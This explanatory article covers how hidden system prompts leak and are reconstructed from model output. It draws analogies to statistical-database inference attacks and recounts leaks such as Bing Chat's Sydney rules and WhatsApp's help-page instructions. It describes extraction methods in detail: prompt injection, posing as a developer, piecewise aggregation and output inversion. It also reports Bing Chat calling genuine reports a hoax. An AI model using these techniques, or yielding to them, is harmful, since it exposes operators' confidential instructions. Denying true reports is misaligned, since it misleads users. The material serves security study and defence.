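# Reconstructing hidden system prompts from fragments of model output

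## Hidden system prompts and how they leak

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before a user's messages to a language model, and the user normally does not see them. A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. System prompts are popular because they take little effort to write. The same model can run a bank's help desk or a pirate-themed toy with only a page of English changed.

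Many companies would rather keep their system prompts secret, but users have recovered some of them. Sometimes a single reply contains the whole prompt. In other cases, someone has to piece it together from fragments collected over many conversations. A fragment is any output that carries some information about the system prompt, whether a quoted phrase, a paraphrase, or a way of behaving. Combining fragments that each reveal little to learn much more about the prompt is called aggregation.

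### How the prompt reaches the model

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives one continuous text, which a small piece of software called a chat template assembles. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, gives an example. The developer's message asks for a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts the pirate instruction first and the question second, each after a marker showing whose turn it is, and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there with a reply that begins "Matey" and explains that helicopters are not food.

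The model keeps no memory between turns, as Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* points out. For each new reply, the application joins the whole conversation together again, and the model processes it from the start, including the system prompt. In real products, the developer's instructions appear alongside conversation history, retrieved documents and tool output (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*).

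### What the prompt contains, and why operators hide it

A system prompt often opens with a role. The one Anthropic wrote for its Claude 4 models begins with the assistant's name, its maker and the current date, as the programmer Simon Willison showed when he went through it. He reads such prompts as lists of things the model used to do before someone told it not to. Further parts cover rules of conduct, the format of answers, and the tools, meaning outside programs that the model can call, such as a web search or an order database. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, the entry for each tool gives its function and the syntax for calling it. (OpenAI reserves "system message" for its own instructions and uses "developer message" for those of its customers. Most other writers call both system prompts.)

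Some prompts also contain information that should not be there. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), warns against including database passwords, API keys (the credentials one program uses to call another) and rules such as a banking chatbot's daily transaction limit.

Companies have a commercial reason to hide their system prompts, because others could use them to copy a product. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) argue that the "secret sauce" of many products is how they use a publicly available model, so anyone with the prompt can more or less replicate the product. *PSM* (2025), a paper about a defence, adds that prompts can also reveal business logic and details of how an application connects to other systems.

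A leaked prompt can also expose safety rules. OWASP describes an attacker who extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and code execution, then writes an attack to get around those rules. OpenAI notes that a detailed policy on dangerous information may contain some of that information, so leaking the rules can be hazardous in itself. If the prompt contains credentials, an attacker who extracts it gains the access they provide.

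OWASP says that the system prompt should not be treated as a secret, and that when credentials leak from one, the real fault is having stored them there. Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak*, a page of advice to developers, concedes that no method against leaks is foolproof and recommends leaving out proprietary details that the task does not need. Keeping sensitive details out of the prompt seems right for passwords and permissions, which can be stored in another system. It is less useful to an operator who fears that the product will be copied, because the model needs the tone and rules that define the product to do its work.

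### Why the model can give it away

The system prompt is text in the same context from which the model generates every reply. Language models routinely repeat, translate and summarise text in their context, and nothing in how they are built prevents them from doing the same with the developer's instructions. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, describe role labels, such as "system" and "user", as conventions within one stream of text. Developers can train a model to rank system instructions above a user's requests. This training changes what the model tends to do, but the model can still reveal the prompt.

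The labels are weak even as signals, and a text's style affects the model more than they do. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports probes of models' internal activity that estimate which speaker the model attributes a text to. Text in the style of the model's own private reasoning scored 83 percent on average as "own reasoning" with no labels around it, and 85 percent with labels that marked it as the user's.

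Serpa and colleagues tested how well models can keep a secret under pressure. They put a random 16-character code into the system prompt, with an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to talk each of 363 models into disclosing the code, and obtained it from 296 of them. One success was enough to count, so the figure shows that these models can leak, but not how often they do. The other 67 are not known to be safe, because the researchers discarded 17 and still had 50 pending.

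A model leaks information about its prompt even if it never quotes it, because any useful prompt changes the replies. OpenAI's rules forbid disclosing confidential instructions even in paraphrases "that could enable reconstruction". If a user asks whether the instructions contain the word "delve", the model should decline, because either yes or no would be informative. But the rules also require honesty, which can reveal an instruction. In another of OpenAI's examples, the hidden instruction is to answer only in metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. In the approved reply, the model says it cannot use miles and gives the distance in kilometres, which is enough for an attentive user to infer the rule. OpenAI also acknowledges that even refusing to answer some cleverly built questions may reveal something.

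### Quoting and inferring

Verbatim extraction gets the model to repeat the system prompt's own words, while prompt inversion infers a prompt from outputs that don't quote it. Guessing from the helicopter reply that the developer asked for a pirate is a simple example of inversion.

An example on Anthropic's advice page shows how an answer can hint at a hidden formula without stating it. An invented assistant is given a proprietary formula for calculating a company's earnings and told never to mention it. The user supplies revenue of $100 million, cost of goods of $40 million, overheads of $30 million and stock compensation of $5 million, and the model answers $35 million. Subtracting the cost of goods and overheads from revenue leaves only $30 million, so the formula presumably adds back the stock compensation. One reply could be a coincidence, but a second that fit the same formula with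 different figures would make that very unlikely.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are often confused with these. Prompt injection replaces the developer's task with the user's. The result can be harmless, as in Serpa and colleagues' example of an assistant set up to summarise a book that writes a cheesecake recipe instead. Jailbreaking aims to produce output that the model's safety rules forbid. Serpa and colleagues classify it as a form of injection, while Nayan and colleagues treat the two as separate goals and add that success at one goal does not establish success at another.

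Verbatim extraction often relies on prompt injection, because the user's request has to override an instruction to keep the system prompt secret. Inversion needs no injection, and Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, use only questions an ordinary customer would ask. Serpa and colleagues therefore leave out a good part of the problem when they define system prompt leakage as an outcome of prompt injection. Nayan and colleagues define it more usefully as unauthorised reconstruction of the prompt from the model's outputs, whether word for word or only in meaning, through one or more queries.

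### What the attacker can do

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. The usual attacker here is a remote user who can only type text and read the replies, with no access to the model's internal numbers or the probabilities it assigns to each next word. This user can ask many questions, include harmless ones, and adapt each question to the last answer. Cost and rate limits restrict the number of questions. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito allow about 100 queries. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov further restrict their attacker to questions that the product supports or suggests. They also consider an outsider who asks nothing and works from replies that other people have published.

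Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito write the set-up as a formula. If *p* is the secret prompt and *q* a query, the service returns *f*ₚ(*q*) = LM(*p*, *q*), the language model's output for the two together. The attacker sends queries *a*₁ to *a*ₖ and forms a guess

*g* = reconstruct(*f*ₚ(*a*₁), …, *f*ₚ(*a*ₖ)).

The attacker combines all the fragments in the "reconstruct" step, which runs on their own computer, where the operator can't see it. The attacker also has no copy of the real prompt to check the result against. *Just Ask* (2026), which uses AI agents for this task, therefore judges success by whether repeated attempts agree with one another and whether different kinds of attempts do too.

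The formula also obscures a difference in memory between the user and the model. A session is one conversation with its own history, and a new session starts without the earlier messages. In Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's set-up, the service resets after every query. The operator may well keep logs, but the model has no access to earlier sessions, while the user has saved every reply. Small leaks add up quickly, as statisticians learned from databases long before chatbots. To respond to the whole series of queries, the operator needs linkage, the ability to tell that several sessions or accounts belong to one person or group, which is difficult. Nayan and colleagues' detector follows the queries within one session, and their threat model excludes attackers who spread the work over several accounts or separately identified sessions.

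### An invented shop assistant

Suppose an online shop for camping gear runs an assistant on a rented model. Its system prompt starts with a persona named Robin, a cheerful former mountain guide. Twenty sentences of rules follow, including that Robin never discusses competitors and always mentions the returns policy when a customer asks about boots. One line sets a maximum discount of 15 percent. The last line gives a code word, "juniper", that unlocks a staff mode in which Robin shows stock levels and purchase prices.

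These parts leak in different ways. The persona affects nearly every reply. A rule shows only when a question touches on it, so recovering a full set of 20 takes many questions. The discount limit can leak without being quoted, because a user who keeps haggling will notice that Robin accepts 15 percent but refuses 16. The code word has no effect on ordinary conversation, so any number of ordinary answers may contain no trace of it. Unless the attacker guesses it, the model has to disclose the line itself.

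### Measuring a reconstruction

Fidelity is how closely a reconstructed prompt matches the text of the original. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give sharply different results. Functional similarity is how closely a model given the reconstructed prompt behaves like one given the original.

Exact match is the strictest measure, because a single wrong word reduces the score to zero. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito apply it sentence by sentence, so every sentence of the prompt must appear somewhere in the guess. They rely more on a looser version, which requires at least 90 percent of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) to appear in the guess in the right order, with gaps allowed. If the prompt were only Robin's 20 rules, all equally long, a guess that reproduced 19 word for word and omitted one would fail the exact test but pass the looser one at 95 percent.

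Token F1 ignores word order and balances the share of the guess's words that appear in the original against the share of the original's words that appear in the guess. BLEU, a score first used in machine translation, accounts for order by counting how many of the guess's sequences of one to four words also occur in the original. It also penalizes guesses that are too short. The table shows illustrative scores, calculated by hand on whole words, for four guesses at the line "Never offer more than 15 percent off". None of the guesses is an exact match.

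| Guess | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Never give more than 15 percent off | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Never offer more than 50 percent off | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Off percent 15 than more offer never | 1.00 | 0 |
| Discounts are capped at fifteen percent | 0.15 | 0 |

A competitor would be happy with the last guess, but it gets a low mark on both scores. Cosine similarity of embeddings is meant to catch such cases. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. For the toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov prefer this measure because someone who wants to clone an app needs the prompt's meaning but not its exact wording. The measure has its own problems with long prompts, and even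 on a short line it may not penalize writing 50 percent instead of 15 as heavily as a shopkeeper would.

Functional similarity should settle such doubts by experiment. A tester would give one model the real prompt and another the reconstruction, ask both for 20 percent off, and see whether both stop at 15. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov instead show the two prompts to another language model, ask whether they would probably produce similar outputs, and report the percentage of yes answers. That percentage is based on predictions of behaviour, which the method doesn't test. The result of a real test would also depend on the questions, because a copy of Robin that lacks only the code word would match the original on everything a normal customer might ask.

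## Statistical databases: how harmless answers add up

A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as how many people a department employs or what they earn in total, while keeping each person's record confidential. Computer scientists showed in the 1970s that a user with enough totals can often work out individual records. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that even a harmless statistic contains small traces of the data behind it, and that someone who correlates enough statistics can infer sensitive facts about one person. Much of this reasoning applies to system prompts, although text is harder to add and subtract than numbers.

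### One salary from two totals

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) uses the example of an invented college with 12 employees, where Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. A user asks for the total of all salaries and gets $194,000, then asks for the total excluding female computer science professors and gets $179,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

An obvious remedy is to refuse questions about very small groups. The database must also refuse questions about nearly everyone, because subtracting the answer for such a group from the answer for the whole database gives the answer for the few people left out. If the minimum is *k* people out of *n*, the database answers only for groups of between *k* and *n* − *k*. With *k* = 2 and *n* = 12, the allowed range is 2 to 10 people, which rules out both questions above.

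A user can still work out Dodd's salary. The database will report that the five women earn $90,000 in total and that the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so Dodd earns the remaining $15,000. Denning and colleagues call the description of the second group a tracker, because it helps the user track down someone who can't be queried directly.

This tracker works only for Dodd, but a "general tracker" works for anyone. It is any group that contains at least 2*k* people and leaves at least 2*k* outside, such as the seven men. The user asks for the total pay of everyone who is male or a female computer science professor ($119,000), and then of everyone who is female or a female computer science professor ($90,000). Together these totals count Dodd twice and every other employee once. The men's and women's separate totals add up to $194,000, and subtracting that again leaves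 Dodd's pay, $15,000. The same steps work for any group too small to ask about directly, whether its members are inside or outside the tracker.

A general tracker can exist if *k* is at most a quarter of the database. A related method that uses two overlapping groups works for *k* up to a third. Denning and colleagues cite a finding that, when every value in a category is equally common, more than 99 percent of possible groups are often trackers, so a user could find one by guessing. They conclude that size limits strict enough to matter would make the database useless for statistics and still not secure it.

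### Auditing the questions

Since the trouble comes from combinations of questions, the database could keep a record of what each user has asked. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, argue that the decision to answer has to depend on this history. They also show that a limit on how far questions may overlap can force an attacker to ask many more of them. If every question covers exactly *k* people, no two questions share more than *r* people, and the user already knows *l* of the values, finding a new one takes at least

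1 + (*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r*

questions. As an illustration, take groups of 100 and a user who knows nobody's value. An overlap limit of ten people forces at least 11 questions, and a limit of one person forces at least 100. If the database stops answering before then, the records are safe.

But the auditor can check only the questions that reach the database, and users also learn things elsewhere. In Dobkin and colleagues' example of political donations, a user who already knows one donor's gift needs just two totals to find another's. Users can also share answers. If one colleague asks for the total of all salaries and another for the total without Dodd's, they can subtract to find Dodd's salary. Neither has a suspicious history, so an auditor can catch them only by linking the two accounts.

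Refusals can also leak information. Suppose three people's salaries add up to 15 and a user asks for the highest. If the highest is 5, answering would reveal that all three earn 5, so the auditor refuses. If it is more than 5, the answer doesn't show who earns what, so the auditor gives it. A user who knows this rule can infer from a refusal that all three earn 5. UT Austin's *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, describes a fix called simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to answer a question from past questions and answers, without looking at the answer to the new one. The user could have predicted the refusal, so it reveals nothing about the data. But Dwork and Roth (2014) warn in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that auditing can take an infeasible amount of computation, and that for a rich enough query language there may be no procedure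 for recognising a dangerous pair of questions.

### How much noise is enough

The other response is to make the answers slightly wrong. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, imagine an employer who asks a health insurer how many staff have a certain condition. The answer was 416 yesterday and is 417 today, after one new person joined, so the newcomer has the condition. If the insurer adds random noise and reports 420 and then 415, the employer can learn very little from the difference.

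The employer could ask the same question many times and average the answers. If the errors are independent and typically about 5, the average of 100 answers is typically off by about 0.5. The insurer can prevent this by always repeating its first answer, but that does not stop an attacker who asks many different questions about overlapping groups.

Dinur and Nissim (2003) analysed that attack in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*. Their database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, such as whether the person has a disease. A query can specify any subset of people, and the answer is a noisy count of those whose bit is 1. The attacker queries on the order of *n* log² *n* random subsets, then computes a candidate database that fits all the answers. If the error in each answer stays well below √*n*, the candidate matches the real database in almost every bit, and the computation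 is fast enough to be practical.

It works because a badly wrong candidate can't fit the answers to many random questions at once. Suppose there are 10,000 people, so that √*n* is 100, and every answer is within 5 of the truth. On a random subset containing about half the population, a candidate that is wrong about 2,500 people will typically miss the true count by around 25. To fit a reported answer, its count has to come within 10 of the truth, which happens at most about a third of the time. After 10,000 such questions, the chance that any candidate this bad still fits is practically zero, so the attacker only needs to find one database that agrees with all the answers.

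The attacker needs to choose subsets freely and ask a great many questions. Steinke and Ullman's rule of thumb is to worry when the number of published values is much larger than the number of people. They compare this to algebra, where enough equations determine the unknowns.

### A budget for privacy loss

According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, this discovery led directly to the definition of differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change what comes out. A mechanism *M*, meaning a randomised procedure for answering questions, is ε-differentially private if

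Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*]

for every set of outputs *S* and every two databases *x* and *x*′ that differ in one person's record. A smaller ε means more privacy and less accurate answers. As an illustration, suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that the database is *x* or *x*′. After one answer with ε = 0.1, the attacker can be at most 52.5 percent sure of either. With ε = 1 the ceiling is 73 percent.

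The definition is useful here because privacy losses add up in a known way. Under basic composition, *k* answers that are each ε-private are together *k*ε-private, so 100 answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10, which is hardly any protection. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) also gives a tighter result, called advanced composition. If the operator accepts a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, the total grows roughly with the square root of *k* when ε is small. For example, with a δ of one in a million, the total for the same 100 answers is about 6.3.

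An operator can therefore set a total ε in advance and divide it among the answers. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing a sum of money, where a more accurate answer to one question leaves less for the rest. Course slides from OpenDP describe a filter that subtracts each answer's ε from the total and refuses any question that needs more than remains. Its refusals don't leak information the way an auditor's can, because they depend only on how much ε the questions need.

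A privacy budget protects data only if everyone who might pool answers shares it. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, a 2026 paper, examines services that look up a customer's documents before a model answers and that give each account its own privacy guarantee. For the noise method it studies, the joint privacy loss from *k* coordinated accounts grows with √*k*, so a hundred accounts would cause about ten times the loss of one.

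### Counting the bits in a prompt

Suppose that a shop assistant's hidden discount limit is a whole number from 0 to 63 percent, and that all 64 values are equally likely. Identifying it takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Six reliable yes/no answers are enough, because each question can halve the range: is the limit above 31, and so on. None of the six answers gives the limit away alone. (This illustration and those that follow use invented numbers.)

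A model's answers are less reliable. If each is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, it carries

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits,

and collecting 6 bits takes at least 22 answers. That is a floor, which simple methods don't reach. An attacker who asks each of the six questions 11 times and takes the majority answer uses 66 questions and gets all six right about 93 percent of the time.

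Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply a bound of this kind to attacks on language models. If the secret is one of *K* equally likely texts, each reply carries at most *I* bits about it, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of being wrong (a different ε from the one in differential privacy), then the number of queries *N* must satisfy

*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1)/*I*.

Suppose a 300-word prompt holds 5 bits per word, or 1,500 bits in total, and the attacker accepts a 1 percent chance of error. If each reply reveals one bit, the attacker needs at least 1,484 queries. But a single reply that quotes the whole prompt reveals all 1,500 bits. So a cap on the number of queries guarantees little unless the amount of information in each reply is also limited.

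Kaneko and Baldwin's main formula, *N* ≥ log₂(1/ε)/*I*, is simpler but less useful here because it leaves out the size of the secret. For the 1,500-bit prompt, it gives a minimum of only 7 queries. It also gives 7 for a one-bit secret, which is wrong because one reliable yes/no answer is enough to reveal it.

The researchers found that attacks took fewer queries when the user could see more of the model's output. They attacked seven models in three ways: extracting system prompts, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. An attack took about a thousand queries when only the answer was visible, about a hundred when the user could also see logits (the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens), and a few dozen when the model's full reasoning was visible. Those counts cover all three kinds of attack, and the description of the set-up lists GPT-4o mini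 and DeepSeek-R1 for jailbreaks only. A system prompt extraction counted as successful if it scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of two texts' wording matches in the same order. The researchers capped each attack at 2,000 queries.

When the information per reply doubled, attackers who adapted each query to the previous replies needed about half as many queries. For attackers who only reworded prepared requests, this relationship largely disappeared. However, the "bits" in these experiments estimate how much a reply reveals about whether the attack succeeds, not about the prompt's wording. The query counts therefore mostly measure how long it takes to find a request that works, and are weaker evidence of how fast fragments add up.

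### Many sessions

Repeated attempts help even an attacker who never combines the answers. If each session independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the prompt, the chance of at least one leak in 300 sessions is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

This result depends on the sessions being independent. Suppose instead that one prompt in a hundred leaks in every session and the other 99 never leak. A randomly chosen prompt then has a 1 percent chance of leaking, whether there is one session or 300. Real assistants are probably somewhere in between, because the same model answers every time and only the random choice of words varies. The 66-question method has the same weakness, since a model that wrongly denies having a discount limit may deny it 11 times out of 11, and the majority vote will then be wrong too.

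Collecting fragments takes longer than waiting for one leak. Suppose each session reveals one sentence of a 20-sentence prompt, chosen at random with equal chances. The first session always gives something new. Once the attacker has *m* sentences, the next new one takes 20/(20 − *m*) sessions on average, so the full set takes

20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 72 sessions.

Collecting 18 of the 20 sentences takes about 42 answers, and the last two take another 30. For someone who wants to copy a product, 18 sentences may well be enough. If the sentences are of equal length and in the right order, they would also pass Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's 90 percent test. But the attacker doesn't know there are 20 sentences and can only notice when new ones stop appearing.

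The least realistic assumption here is that every sentence is equally likely to appear, since a persona shows up far more often than a rarely used rule. If one sentence appears in only one session in a thousand, that sentence alone takes 1,000 sessions on average to collect.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An attacker could calculate Dodd's salary exactly because every total was a correct sum of known records. Model output doesn't allow such exact subtraction. A model can invent a rule it was never given, or paraphrase one rule in two ways that look like separate rules, so the attacker has to judge which sentences belong to the prompt. But developers write prompts in ordinary language with familiar phrases, so a reader can often guess the rest of a sentence from half of it, without another query. Knowing half the salaries in a college, by contrast, tells an attacker little about the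 others.

Denning and colleagues also assumed that nobody changes the records during the attack. But developers revise prompts, sometimes without notice, and an attacker who combines fragments from before and after a revision may reconstruct a prompt that never existed. A revision can also help the attacker. If the assistant starts behaving differently overnight, the attacker can compare old and new replies to infer what changed, much as comparing 416 with 417 revealed one new employee.

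The privacy budget is the hardest part to apply to system prompts. Differential privacy hides one person among many, and the statistics remain useful because they hardly depend on any individual. A system prompt is a single record, and it would be useless if it barely affected the replies. A developer could apply the guarantee to a single confidential line, such as the discount limit, but with ε = 0.1, changing that line could alter the probability of any reply by only about 10 percent. An assistant that almost always refused a 20 percent discount when the limit was 15 percent would have to refuse it nearly as often when the limit was 25 percent.

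## Prompts extracted from public chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Most of the prompts leaked from well-known products appeared in the output as quotations, so readers did not have to infer them from noisy answers. Some appeared in pieces, and readers still had to judge whether the pieces were genuine and belonged together.

### Bing Chat

Microsoft opened a limited preview of Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model, on 7 February 2023. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reports that Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, obtained its hidden instructions a day later through prompt injection. The instructions included the assistant's codename, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it.

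Liu got the text piece by piece. Forbes' *Hacker Reveals Microsoft’s New AI-Powered Bing Chat Search Secrets* reports that Bing Chat first refused because the instructions were confidential and permanent, but quoted their opening line, including the codename, in the same reply. Liu asked about the name and then about the sentences that followed, five at a time. In an interview reposted as *Bing chatbot says it feels 'violated and exposed' after attack*, he says that getting the first few lines and the codename helped him obtain more. This is about the simplest form of aggregation, since each reply continued where the previous one stopped and Liu only had to keep them in order.

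Another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the rules separately on Thursday of that week by posing as an OpenAI developer. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) includes von Hagen's copy in full, and according to Willison, a single request produced the whole document. By Friday, Liu's original request had stopped working. Liu told Ars Technica he would be surprised if Microsoft had done more than adjust a content filter, then got the prompt again by another method.

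Warren's *These are Microsoft’s Bing AI secret rules*, published in The Verge, lists 38 rules but doesn't say who extracted them. All 38 also appear in von Hagen's copy, which has one more. The wording is nearly identical, apart from small differences such as commas and a few damaged lines.

| Rule | Von Hagen's copy | The Verge's list |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | "English, #X, Bi, Español, Français or Deutsch" | "English, 中文, 日本語, Español, Français, or Deutsch" |
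| Suggestions for the user's next message | Breaks off at "Booking flight ticket.. perform" | Rules out tasks Sydney can't perform, such as booking a flight or sending an email |
| Long content such as poems and code | "uses responses that's longer-format content" | Requires code blocks for such content |
| Requests for copyrighted content | Apologise and summarise briefly | Missing |

Most of this looks like the result of copying errors. Text-recognition software probably misread 中文, the Chinese word for written Chinese, as "#X" in a screenshot. The Verge's list fills the gaps in three of von Hagen's lines, and his copy has the rule on copyrighted requests that the list lacks, so the two together give a fuller text than either alone.

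Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine and called them "part of an evolving list of controls". Her confirmation didn't establish that either list was complete or exact.

In the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the leaked Bing Chat prompts were neither wholly real nor complete. A Microsoft manager had indicated that the real prompt included sample conversations, which the leaked versions lacked, and some versions mentioned abilities that Bing Chat was unlikely to have had. The commenter considered the leaks useless as evidence, since the model might have invented any particular line.

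Another commenter had reproduced the text many times and thought it still carried information, because asking in different ways shows which parts vary. They had also got Bing Chat to summarise, and later quote, a sample conversation with someone called "Human A". If that conversation was genuine, the sceptic was right that the published lists were incomplete, but the missing part could also be recovered. The second commenter has the better argument about the rules in the table, because two people obtained almost the same sentences by different routes and Microsoft acknowledged the rules. An odd claim found in only one screenshot deserves much less trust.

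### Public collections

By 2026, people were extracting prompts from many chatbots and filing them in public archives. The best-known archive belongs to Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who describes himself as an AI hobbyist from Iceland. In May 2025 he obtained a 16,739-word prompt for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. *Claude's system prompt* (2025) compares it with the 2,218-word prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT.

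A year later, Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post examined Johnson's prompts in *See the hidden rules behind AI. Then use them to rewrite this article*. The prompts range from 2,300 to 27,000 words, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek summary of his article. Many of the rules concern personality or company policy. Claude must never reproduce song lyrics, and ChatGPT must avoid certain stock phrases. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, must not mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI apparently added that rule after users noticed that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

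Few people would guess the goblin rule from ordinary programming help, because such help seldom mentions goblins anyway. Verbatim extraction recovers rules like this along with the rest of the prompt, so these collections are likely to be more complete than anything inferred from behaviour.

The archive has kept growing. billionsnetwork's *The instructions behind the machine* analyses about 250 of its files, from 12 AI developers, dating from 2024 to 2026. The longest prompts are about 200 times as long as the shortest. One prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has about 33,800 words because it combines the persona, safety rules, memory, copyright rules and full tool definitions. That is more than the Post's upper figure, perhaps because the two sources examined different models or counted differently.

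The archive is on GitHub, which keeps earlier versions of files, so readers can follow how a prompt changed. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's system prompt* recommends the archive for that purpose and notes that Claude's prompt is full of small fixes. But a file in this well-known archive may not be genuine, since it is only as reliable as the extraction that produced it.

### Hidden rules in WhatsApp's help pages

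In October 2026, the privacy company Redact found over a hundred hidden instructions for the chatbot that answers WhatsApp support questions. The instructions came from the source code of public help pages, not from the chatbot's replies. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had left them in the code, where they weren't visible on the page but anyone who opened the source could read them.

Wired broke the story, and several outlets relayed it. Redact searched 545 help pages and found 102 blocks of instructions on about 80 of them, according to TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste*. A block on the page about deleting an account barred the chatbot from recommending that users contact any data protection authority. Another barred it from mentioning privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, even if the user brought them up. Infobae's *Un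 fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) adds a rule against mentioning features not yet public. Redact's founder, Dan Saltman, said that many of the instructions were simple and directed users to official support channels. To protect minors, one block forbade the chatbot to suggest that they give a false age.

There is unusually good evidence that the text was real. РБК-Украина's *Скандальный слив кода* reports that journalists found the instructions in archived copies of the pages from 9 October. WhatsApp's spokesman, Joshua Breckman, acknowledged that the text was meant for the chatbot and blamed a technical error. He said the company wanted its support bots to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice, but didn't say how long the text had been exposed. Meta removed it after Wired's enquiry, by 18 October.

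Redact could read every page it searched and copy the exact words, which was much easier than extracting them by questioning the chatbot. The blocks carried the label "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", which suggests that software added each one to the model's context when the matching help page was relevant. If so, a user would have to raise some 80 topics to get all the blocks into the context, and then get the model to reveal them accurately. But as TecnoAndroid points out, the investigation documents the rules Meta prepared, not actual conversations, so it doesn't show how often the chatbot followed them. It also doesn't reveal whatever general prompt the chatbot had besides the blocks.

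### How anyone knows that a prompt is genuine

A fluent list of rules from a model may be invented, and there is no page source to check it against. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned at the time that the model might have hallucinated Liu's text. Liu found a date in it odd, but noted that repeated attempts produced similar text.

Repeating an extraction helps to check it because a list of instructions the model made up should change from one attempt to the next. Agreement between people who used different methods is better evidence, since a leading question can produce the same wrong answer every time. Even so, they are all questioning the same model, which may have learned a false or outdated version of the prompt during training and repeat it to everyone.

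Text extracted from a model can be genuine without being part of its system prompt. Willison recounts that while Richard Weiss was extracting Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt, the model also produced a 14,000-token document that it called the "Soul overview". Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real, but said that it was part of the model's training.

A changing date can distinguish a prompt in the model's context from text memorised in training. If today's extraction contains today's date and tomorrow's contains tomorrow's, at least that line very probably comes from the current context. One LessWrong commenter considered early ChatGPT leaks more trustworthy than the Bing ones partly for this reason. Similarly, another noted that the Bing text changed when Microsoft updated the product, which memorisation would not explain.

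A model's statements about whether an extracted prompt is genuine are weak evidence. *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* (Edwards, 2023) describes how Bing Chat responded when users showed it a report on Liu's extraction. It called the report false and the screenshot a fabrication, and in one reply it called the whole affair a hoax. In other sessions it partly accepted the report. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the rules were genuine. A model's confirmation is no more reliable than its denial, because the model may simply be agreeing with the user.

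### What developers publish

Where a developer publishes a prompt, readers can check an extraction against it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, shared system prompts, but found no such transparency for the main systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. xAI's public repository covered Grok on its website and on X, and extra text that xAI inserted before some prompts.

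In April 2026, Willison (2026) wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic was the only major AI developer to publish the prompts of its chat products. This conflicts with the institute's finding, but he may not count xAI as a major developer, or may judge its repository differently.

Anthropic's published text also has gaps. The institute cites Willison's observation that it omits the descriptions of the model's tools, which can be long. Willison describes the training document that Anthropic later released as over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published Opus 4.5 prompt. The published prompt is therefore very roughly 3,500 tokens, while the extracted file for Sonnet 4.6 has 33,800 words. The comparison is rough because the files belong to different models, but the difference in length helps explain why people still extract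 prompts from a company that publishes them.

Suppose a system prompt has been published only in part, and an extracted version matches every published paragraph, then continues with tool descriptions. The match makes those descriptions more believable, but it doesn't prove they are real. The model could have learned the published paragraphs in training or found them through a web search, and then invented the rest.

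Anna Neumann, Yulu Pi and Jat Singh studied 1,309 real system prompts and users' views. They found that 89 percent of participants wanted greater transparency about system prompts, according to RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026).

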